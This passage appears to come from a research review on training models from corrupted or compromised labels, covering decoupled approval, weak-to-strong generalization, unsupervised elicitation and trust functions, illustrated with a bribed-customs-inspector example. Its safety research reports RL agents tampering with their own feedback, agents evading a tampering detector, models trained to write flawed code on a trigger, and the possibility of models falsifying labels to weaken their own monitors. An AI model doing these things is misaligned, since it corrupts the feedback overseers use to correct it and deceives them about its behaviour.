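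The robot can learn the true rewards if it can get information about a room while in a different one. Suppose the house has only a kitchen and a shower, each worth either 0 or 1, and the robot's observations can be wrong in at most one of them. If it can observe only the room it is in, and it observes 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower, then both readings may be right, both rooms may be worth 0, or both may be worth 1. Now suppose it can learn about both rooms from either one, perhaps by asking its owner, and gets those same values in each room. The kitchen must then be worth 0 and the shower 1, because otherwise its observations would be wrong in both rooms.

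More generally, the robot can learn the true reward of every situation if it can get reports on each one from a place known to be safe, or from more than twice as many places as could be corrupt. If at most two places are corrupt, reports from five places are enough, because at least three must be right.

A developer could treat an expert with plenty of time as the safe place, or use several AI judges to supply the five reports. But five judges that share a blind spot can all be wrong, which exceeds the limit of two corrupt reports. The proof also assumes that corruption depends on where a report comes from and not on what it is about, so it doesn't cover an owner who is mistaken about showers and gives the same wrong report in every room.

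When no such reports are available, Everitt and colleagues suggest choosing at random among situations with a high observed reward instead of always taking the highest. If at most 0.1% of situations are corrupt and good ones are plentiful, the robot loses at most about 6% of the possible reward. This works best when the robot can stay in the situation it picks.

### Decoupled approval

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, turned the idea of learning from elsewhere into a training method. It asks the supervisor about a different action from the one the model takes:

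1. The model draws two actions independently, using its current probabilities for each possible action.
2. It carries out one of them.
3. The supervisor says how much they approve of the other.
4. The action that the model carried out may corrupt this approval score before the model receives it.
5. Training uses the score to make the action that the supervisor judged more or less likely.

Suppose the model can either work, which deserves a score of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next score. It currently chooses each half the time.

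| Action the supervisor judges | Score if the model works | Score if the model tampers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| Tamper | 0 | 10 | 5 |

In ordinary training, the supervisor judges the action the model took, so working scores 1, tampering scores 10, and the model learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, tampering raises the scores of both actions equally. Working still scores one point higher, as it would without tampering, so the model learns to work.

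Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The agent received its feedback through the distance between two blocks, so it could tamper with the feedback by pushing them. An agent trained in the standard way tampered in 78% of episodes and collected hardly any apples. Penalizing the agent when a detector flagged tampering didn't help, because the agent learned to evade the detector by moving the blocks a little at a time.

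Most of the reduction in tampering came before decoupling. Tampering fell to 18% when a supervisor rated each action for its long-term consequences and the agent optimized only for the next rating, which left it no reason to set up chances to tamper later. Decoupling reduced the figure to 6%, the same as for an agent whose reward was out of its reach. With a second learning algorithm, tampering fell from 26% to 12%.

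The method assumes that the supervisor can accurately judge actions that never happened, including their later effects. In the experiment, the supervisor was a program that had already learned the game. The proof also assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the score whichever action the supervisor is judging. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. If tampering added 10 only to the score for tampering, the averages in the table would be 1 for working and 5 for tampering, and the model would learn to tamper.

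That makes decoupled approval a poor defence against the models in Wen and colleagues' study. A persuasive wrong answer raises approval of that answer whenever an annotator reads it, whatever else the model does. An AI judge's preference for its own style has the same effect. The method works better against behaviour that makes a labeler rate everything more generously, such as flattering a user who then gives high ratings for the rest of the day.

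### Evidence of deliberate mislabeling

A model mislabels deliberately if it has the right answer and records a different one for some purpose. Researchers have shown that models can deceive when set up to do so. Wen and colleagues list one study that instructed a model to mislead people, one that trained a model to write flawed code when a trigger appeared, and one that rewarded known kinds of misleading behaviour. These studies don't show how often a model would deceive unprompted, or whether it would falsify labels to weaken its own oversight.

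Results from such models may not carry over to learned exploitation either. Wen and colleagues tested a detector for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It identified flawed programs from the model with the trigger almost perfectly, but did little better than chance on their own RLHF models. Perhaps those models had no internal sign of deception because they had learned which answers win approval without representing that the answers were wrong.

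The self-preference studies offer a little evidence that judges don't favour their own answers intentionally. A judge that wanted to promote its own answers should find this easier when it can see the authors' names, but the judges tested by Ansari and colleagues became slightly less biased when they saw them. However, these judges had nothing to gain from promoting their own answers, and could perhaps have recognised them without the names.

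A more direct test would have a model label the same transcripts twice, once as a routine exercise and once after being told that the labels will train a monitor for the model itself. A model with an unintended bias should make about the same errors both times. If it were more lenient only when told about the monitor, that would be much stronger evidence of intent. Equal results would be harder to interpret, because a model that recognised the test could label honestly until it was over.

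## Using what a model already knows to correct bad labels

Before a language model sees any labels, developers pretrain it to continue text from a very large collection. The resulting model may already be able to tell a correct proof from a faulty one, or an ordinary invoice from a suspicious one. Labels would then only have to show which of these abilities the developer wants, and they might do so even if many of them were wrong. Pretraining would supply some of the outside information that labels alone lack.

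In weak-to-strong training, a strong model learns from a weaker labeler's answers and ideally becomes more accurate than the labeler. Easy-to-hard generalization trains the model only on cases people can label with confidence and relies on it to handle harder ones. Unsupervised elicitation looks for labels that are consistent with each other according to the model, without using any outside labels.

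A capable model may also be able to predict what the labeler would write, though, and training can bring out that ability instead.

### Strong students with weak teachers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested the idea with OpenAI's models. They trained a small model (the teacher) on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model (the student) on those labels, mistakes included. They then measured the gap between the teacher and the same large model trained on correct labels, and what share of it the student recovered. For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and the large model trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered (75 − 60) / (90 − 60), or 50%, of the gap.

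On 22 sets of language questions, the largest student typically recovered about 25% of the gap when it learned from the smallest teacher. It recovered nearly 80% when training also rewarded confident predictions, including ones that contradicted the label. Students usually recovered only about 10% on the task closest to RLHF, predicting which chatbot answer people prefer.

The large models had probably read something close to the answers during pretraining, which would make the task artificially easy. Burns and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with image models that had never seen a category label. Their teacher labeled 56.6% of photographs correctly. One student trained on those labels reached 64.2% accuracy, compared with 74.9% when trained on correct labels.

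Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that weak labels can bring out a feature from pretraining, at least in two-layer networks. They assume that pretraining has narrowed down where the feature lies, so the student needs far fewer examples than the teacher did. They also assume that the teacher is nearly right about the task, which would not be true of a bribed inspector. The teacher's remaining error limits how accurate the student is guaranteed to become.

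### Learning the labeler instead of the truth

A student that fits its labels perfectly repeats all of its teacher's mistakes, so it recovers nothing. Burns and colleagues point out that ordinary training would produce such a student if labels were unlimited, so the method works only if training stops before the student fully copies the teacher. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen every example once. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the recovered share by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

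Results also depend on how easily the student can predict the mistakes. Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with the same error rate. When they flipped labels at random, students often kept improving throughout training. When they flipped the labels of the longest questions, students learned the mistakes much faster than they learned a weak model's. In the most extreme test, every question included a sentence stating the teacher's answer. The average share recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%, and with the reward for confidence it fell from about 80% to 5%.

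In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones. This result may be too optimistic, because pretraining had not taught these students to predict the output of small models. Pretraining does teach models to predict what people write, so future models may imitate human labelers much more easily.

In the hypothetical port, the broker's name has much the same effect as that added sentence, because a model that sees the name can predict which frauds the bribed inspectors will clear. According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest, so the most accurate teacher isn't always the best one. If the office left the broker's name out of the data, the model couldn't copy an error that depends only on the name. But the cargo or route might reveal the broker, and the model would still underestimate the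 risk of fraud in cargo imported mainly by favoured brokers.

What a model learned earlier can be biased too. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, within its framework, briefly training a pretrained model on weak labels doesn't reliably lead to the truth, even with unlimited data. When both the weak labels and the model's earlier learning are biased, mixing them generally can't remove the bias.

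A teacher's errors can be systematic without any dishonesty. A model that has mostly seen cows in pastures and camels in deserts may judge the animal partly by the background. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) analyses such errors in a simplified setting. If unusual backgrounds are equally common in both models' training data, a student trained on enough of the teacher's labels always beats the teacher. If they aren't, the student may fail to improve on the teacher however many labels it gets.

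In tests on images, the student improved when it was retrained on the examples it was most confident about. This could backfire in the port, where a model trained on the inspectors' labels would be most confident that the favoured brokers are honest.

Flawed labels can still prepare a model to learn from correct ones. Burns and colleagues trained large models on weak labels and then used correct labels to fit a probe, a simple formula that reads an answer from a model's internal activity. The probe was right 78% of the time on average, compared with 72% for a probe on the original model and 82% for full training on correct labels. Training on the weak labels therefore made correct answers easier to read from the model's activity. An office with some trusted labels could try this, but the experiment tested only labels with a weak model's mistakes.

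### Training where the labels are reliable

Burns and colleagues also tested easy-to-hard generalization on chess puzzles, which have difficulty ratings. They trained models on puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they varied from 800 to 1,300. The models often improved on puzzles rated up to 1,500 or more, but on puzzles rated above 2,000 they did about as well as before this training, or slightly worse.

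With a compromised labeler, the "easy" cases are the ones the labeler has no reason to mislabel. The port's inspectors label ordinary brokers' declarations fairly honestly, so the office could train a model on those and apply it to the favoured brokers. This would work if favoured brokers cheat in the same ways as everyone else. However, predicting the truth and predicting what the inspector would write give nearly the same answers on ordinary brokers' declarations, so those labels can't show which the model has learned to do. If the model has learned about the bribes from another source, it could do either for the favoured brokers.

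### Searching for labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, trained models without outside labels. Their method, internal coherence maximization, looks for a set of labels with a high score on

α × P − I.

P measures how well the labels predict one another, I counts the contradictions among them, and α sets the balance between the two. To calculate P, the method hides each label in turn, shows the model all the other labeled examples, and adds up the log probabilities the model gives to the hidden labels. Peer prediction also scores answers by how well they predict other answers, but it compares answers from different labelers.

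The method penalizes contradictions because labels are also easy to predict if they are all the same. Suppose the model must label two statements, "lying is more harmless than honesty" and the reverse. Marking both "true" would be a contradiction. Marking only one of them "true" is consistent whichever one it is, so the method relies on the model's understanding of "harmless" to choose between them.

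Trying every possible set of labels would take too long, so the method builds one up gradually:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, such as eight.
2. Pick an example and give it the label that the model finds most likely, given the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, compare the consistent alternatives and keep the one with the best score.
4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, keep it only with some probability, which is lower for bigger falls and later in the search.
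5. Repeat from step 2, sometimes returning to examples that already have labels.

Wen and colleagues then trained models on the labels they had found. The table shows the models' accuracy with different sources of labels.

| Task | Benchmark or human labels | Labels from GPT-4o | Labels from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking school maths solutions | 78.1% (correct labels) | 75.1% | 77.0% |
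| Spotting common misconceptions | 92.0% (correct labels) | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the better chatbot answer | 65.5% (crowdworkers' labels) | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% (correct labels) | 77.0% | 79.7% |

The blog posts are the clearest case of a model doing better without human labels. People labeled only 60% of the test pairs and 54% of the training pairs correctly, so training on their labels would have wasted much of the model's ability.

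The researchers also trained a reward model this way and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant scored about the same as one trained with Anthropic's human labels. It was better at chat and safety but worse at maths and code.

The method can find only concepts salient to the model, meaning ones it readily uses to sort the examples. To show this, Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem containing the word "sun". They asked the model which of two poems was better without mentioning this preference, and the method did no better than guessing. A customs office would have the same problem if "fraud" depended on a local rule that the model never learned.

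### Simpler methods and larger datasets

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues examined which parts of the method matter in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026). They first showed the model a few examples with random labels, which alone closed 53–93% of the performance gap between giving no examples and giving many correctly labeled ones. The examples apparently made the task clearer despite their uninformative labels.

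A better method removed contradictions among the model's own answers, then used the answers as examples for the next round. Prompting with these examples closed 83–100% of the gap, and training the model on the answers closed 91–99% of the corresponding gap.

These results came from training sets of about 2,000 examples. With about 30,000, training on correct labels raised accuracy by roughly another 10 percentage points. The simple methods gained less, and in most cases nothing. Some fell to 50–55% accuracy, close to guessing. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that larger training runs teach the model something new, which elicitation can't do. They didn't test internal coherence maximization at this size.

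They also had trouble reproducing the original results. With the published code and the same settings, the accuracy of the labels for chatbot answers rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46%. On the misconceptions test, the rule against contradictions grouped answers by whether they were true, so one obviously false answer could determine the labels of others that the model was unsure about. This makes the 90.9% in the table weaker evidence than it looks.

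### Three stress tests

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual test datasets are too convenient. Truth is their most salient feature, they contain about as many true examples as false ones, and every question has a definite answer. The researchers built datasets that lacked these advantages and tried the following methods on Llama 3.1 models with 8 or 70 billion parameters:

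| Method | Outside labels | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | None | Compares the probabilities of "true" and "false" |
| Random examples | None | Adds examples with random labels to the question |
| Bootstrapping | None | Adds examples that the model has labeled itself |
| Consistency probe | None | Finds a pattern that gives a claim and its opposite confident, opposite scores |
| Main-difference probe | None | Finds the pattern that differs most between a claim and its opposite |
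| Easy-to-hard probe | Easy cases | Learns from simple comparisons of size |
| Combined probe | Easy cases | Trains for consistency and on the easy cases together |
| Ensemble | None or easy cases | Combines up to 256 probes, weighted by agreement or by success on easy cases |

For comparison, the researchers also trained probes and wrote prompts using correct labels. An unsupervised probe can separate true claims from false ones without identifying which group is true, so they helped these probes by using whichever assignment gave the better result.

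In the test of salient features, the model chose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem. The question also attributed one of the two answers, chosen at random, to a professor. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2, perhaps because these features are less salient to the model than a professor's opinion.

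Similar problems appeared with real text. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, the answers of every method except the ensembles of main-difference probes matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. When the task was to identify sexually explicit online comments, the answers of every method except bootstrapping matched the comments' toxicity about as well as their sexual explicitness, or better.

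Unbalanced data had mixed effects. The two unsupervised probes worked as well or better when all the maths solutions in their training data were wrong, but much worse when all were right. The more realistic test used sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, almost every method rated a safe sequence as safer than a malicious one at most 75% of the time.

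The exception was the easy-to-hard probe, which doesn't use the unbalanced data. It reached 87% with the larger Llama model but only 67% with the smaller one. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) also reports that performance was already low with balanced data, partly because of salient features such as length.

To test how methods handle questions without a definite answer, the researchers mixed maths solutions with political opinions. A good method should score the maths solutions very high or very low and the opinions in the middle. The researchers measured how much of the variation in scores came from the maths. This share approaches 100% for an ideal method and is 50% for one that scores both types alike. Every method stayed below 60%, even though some were good at checking the maths. Bootstrapping ended up labeling all the politically liberal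 answers as correct.

Combining methods sometimes helped, but never reliably. The ensembles that avoided political leaning still failed to avoid toxicity in the comments. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures may go unnoticed, because people would use these methods mainly where they have no correct labels to check the results against.

### When the labeler is the salient feature

The professor's opinion in the maths test stands in for a labeler's. The labels a compromised labeler would write can also be salient and consistent, and may be easier to predict than the truth. Suppose a model's average log probability per label is ln 0.80 if the labels follow the truth and ln 0.95 if they follow an inspector's habits. For 100 declarations, P is then about −22 for the true labels and −5 for the inspector's. If neither set contains contradictions, internal coherence maximization will score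 the inspector's labels higher, even though nobody supplied it with any of them.

This can happen only if the model has learned the labeler's habits. A pretrained model probably has no information about which brokers pay bribes in a particular port, unless someone also trains it on the port's records or includes them in the prompt. It has learned much more about what people generally believe and which chatbot answers they tend to like, so the risk is greater in RLHF. The risk may be greater still when the labeler is a closely related AI model.

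The professor was right only half the time, but real labelers are usually right much more often. Even the port's inspectors label 95.5% of declarations correctly, so a few easy cases with trusted labels would do little to distinguish "true" from "what the inspector would write". As with the other checks on the port, the developer needs trusted labels for cases where the two differ.

### Learning when to trust a teacher

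A developer could also discard the weak labels that are most likely to be wrong. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) trains a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activity whether the teacher's answer is right. Training this network requires correct labels, but they can come from a related dataset. The developer then trains the student only on the labels that the network rates most likely to be right.

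In one test on general-knowledge questions, the teacher had 1 billion parameters and the student 13 billion. The student's accuracy was 73.8% before training, 74.7% after training on randomly chosen weak labels, 80.9% after training on high-scoring weak labels, and 81.2% after training on correct labels. In competition maths, students trained on high-scoring labels achieved 89–92% of the improvement that correct labels gave. On chess puzzles, some students did better with high-scoring labels than with correct ones, but two of the larger students achieved only 76–78% of the improvement that correct labels gave. The scores also became less reliable when the researchers applied them to a different type of task, such as chess after multiple-choice questions.

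A sample of trusted labels can help set the cut-off. If n checked labels score above a cut-off chosen in advance, and a share r of them are wrong, then with 95% confidence the true share of wrong labels is at most

r + √(ln 20 / (2n)).

If 2% of 300 checked labels are wrong, the limit is about 9%. In the researchers' example, keeping the share of wrong labels below 10% meant discarding about 84% of the weak labels.

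These experiments used only smaller models' ordinary mistakes. A network trained on such mistakes may learn to recognise signs of uncertainty, which a deliberate lie may not produce. Human labelers provide no internal activity to examine. Even if the method worked in the port, discarding the false "no fraud" labels would not reveal the hidden frauds.

### Telling the model about its evaluator

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) keep the flawed feedback but tell the model what is wrong with it by including a description of the evaluator in each training example. When the model is in use, the developer describes a better evaluator than any described in training, hoping the model will behave accordingly.

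In one experiment, researchers trained a model on political articles with a known progressive or conservative slant, each paired with a description, and then asked it for unbiased writing. Its writing was even-handed in 64.8% of cases, compared with 49.8% for a model trained on the same articles without descriptions. Random descriptions did not help. The original model had scored 82.0% before this training, so the descriptions prevented a little under half of the decline. The grader was an AI model related to the one that wrote the articles, which could have affected the scores.

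In the other experiment, a model checked users' answers to simple sums. Rejecting a wrong answer always earned 1 point, while approving one earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on how easily the evaluator was swayed. A model that didn't know which evaluator it faced therefore had little reason to reject wrong answers. The researchers told the model how easily each evaluator was swayed, and later tested it with an evaluator who couldn't be swayed at all. Its average rate of wrongly approving answers was 21.6%, compared with 47.9% without the descriptions. Results varied widely between runs, with training succeeding in six of nine and failing in three.

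These errors were systematic, and the researchers knew exactly what they were. A customs office rarely has that knowledge, but the excess-pairing test could provide some of it. The office could record each pair's excess share in the training data and then have the model predict with that share set to zero. Like dropping suspect labels, this would still underestimate the risk from brokers who had steered their worst cargo to bribed inspectors.

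### Ordinary mistakes and self-interested ones

The experiments differ in how closely their errors resemble those of a compromised labeler.

| Experiment | Source of the errors | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong training, trust functions | A smaller model | Ordinary mistakes |
| Labels flipped on the longest questions | The researchers | Systematic |
| Cows, camels and backgrounds | Unbalanced training data | Systematic |
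| Internal coherence maximization | The model's own labels | Ordinary mistakes |
| Stress tests | Misleading features, unbalanced data and unanswerable questions | Partly systematic |
| Evaluation-conditioned training | Slanted articles and rewards for agreement | Systematic and known |

None of these labelers had anything to gain from a wrong label. Canavan and colleagues say they didn't study AI models that might deliberately interfere with elicitation.

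A labeler with a stake in the result could choose errors that the model's earlier learning is unlikely to correct. For example, a company that wants a chatbot to recommend its painkiller would have trouble if the drug were old, because the model's pretraining data would include thousands of pages about side effects that contradict the false labels. If the drug came out after pretraining, the model would have learned little about it except from the company's annotators.
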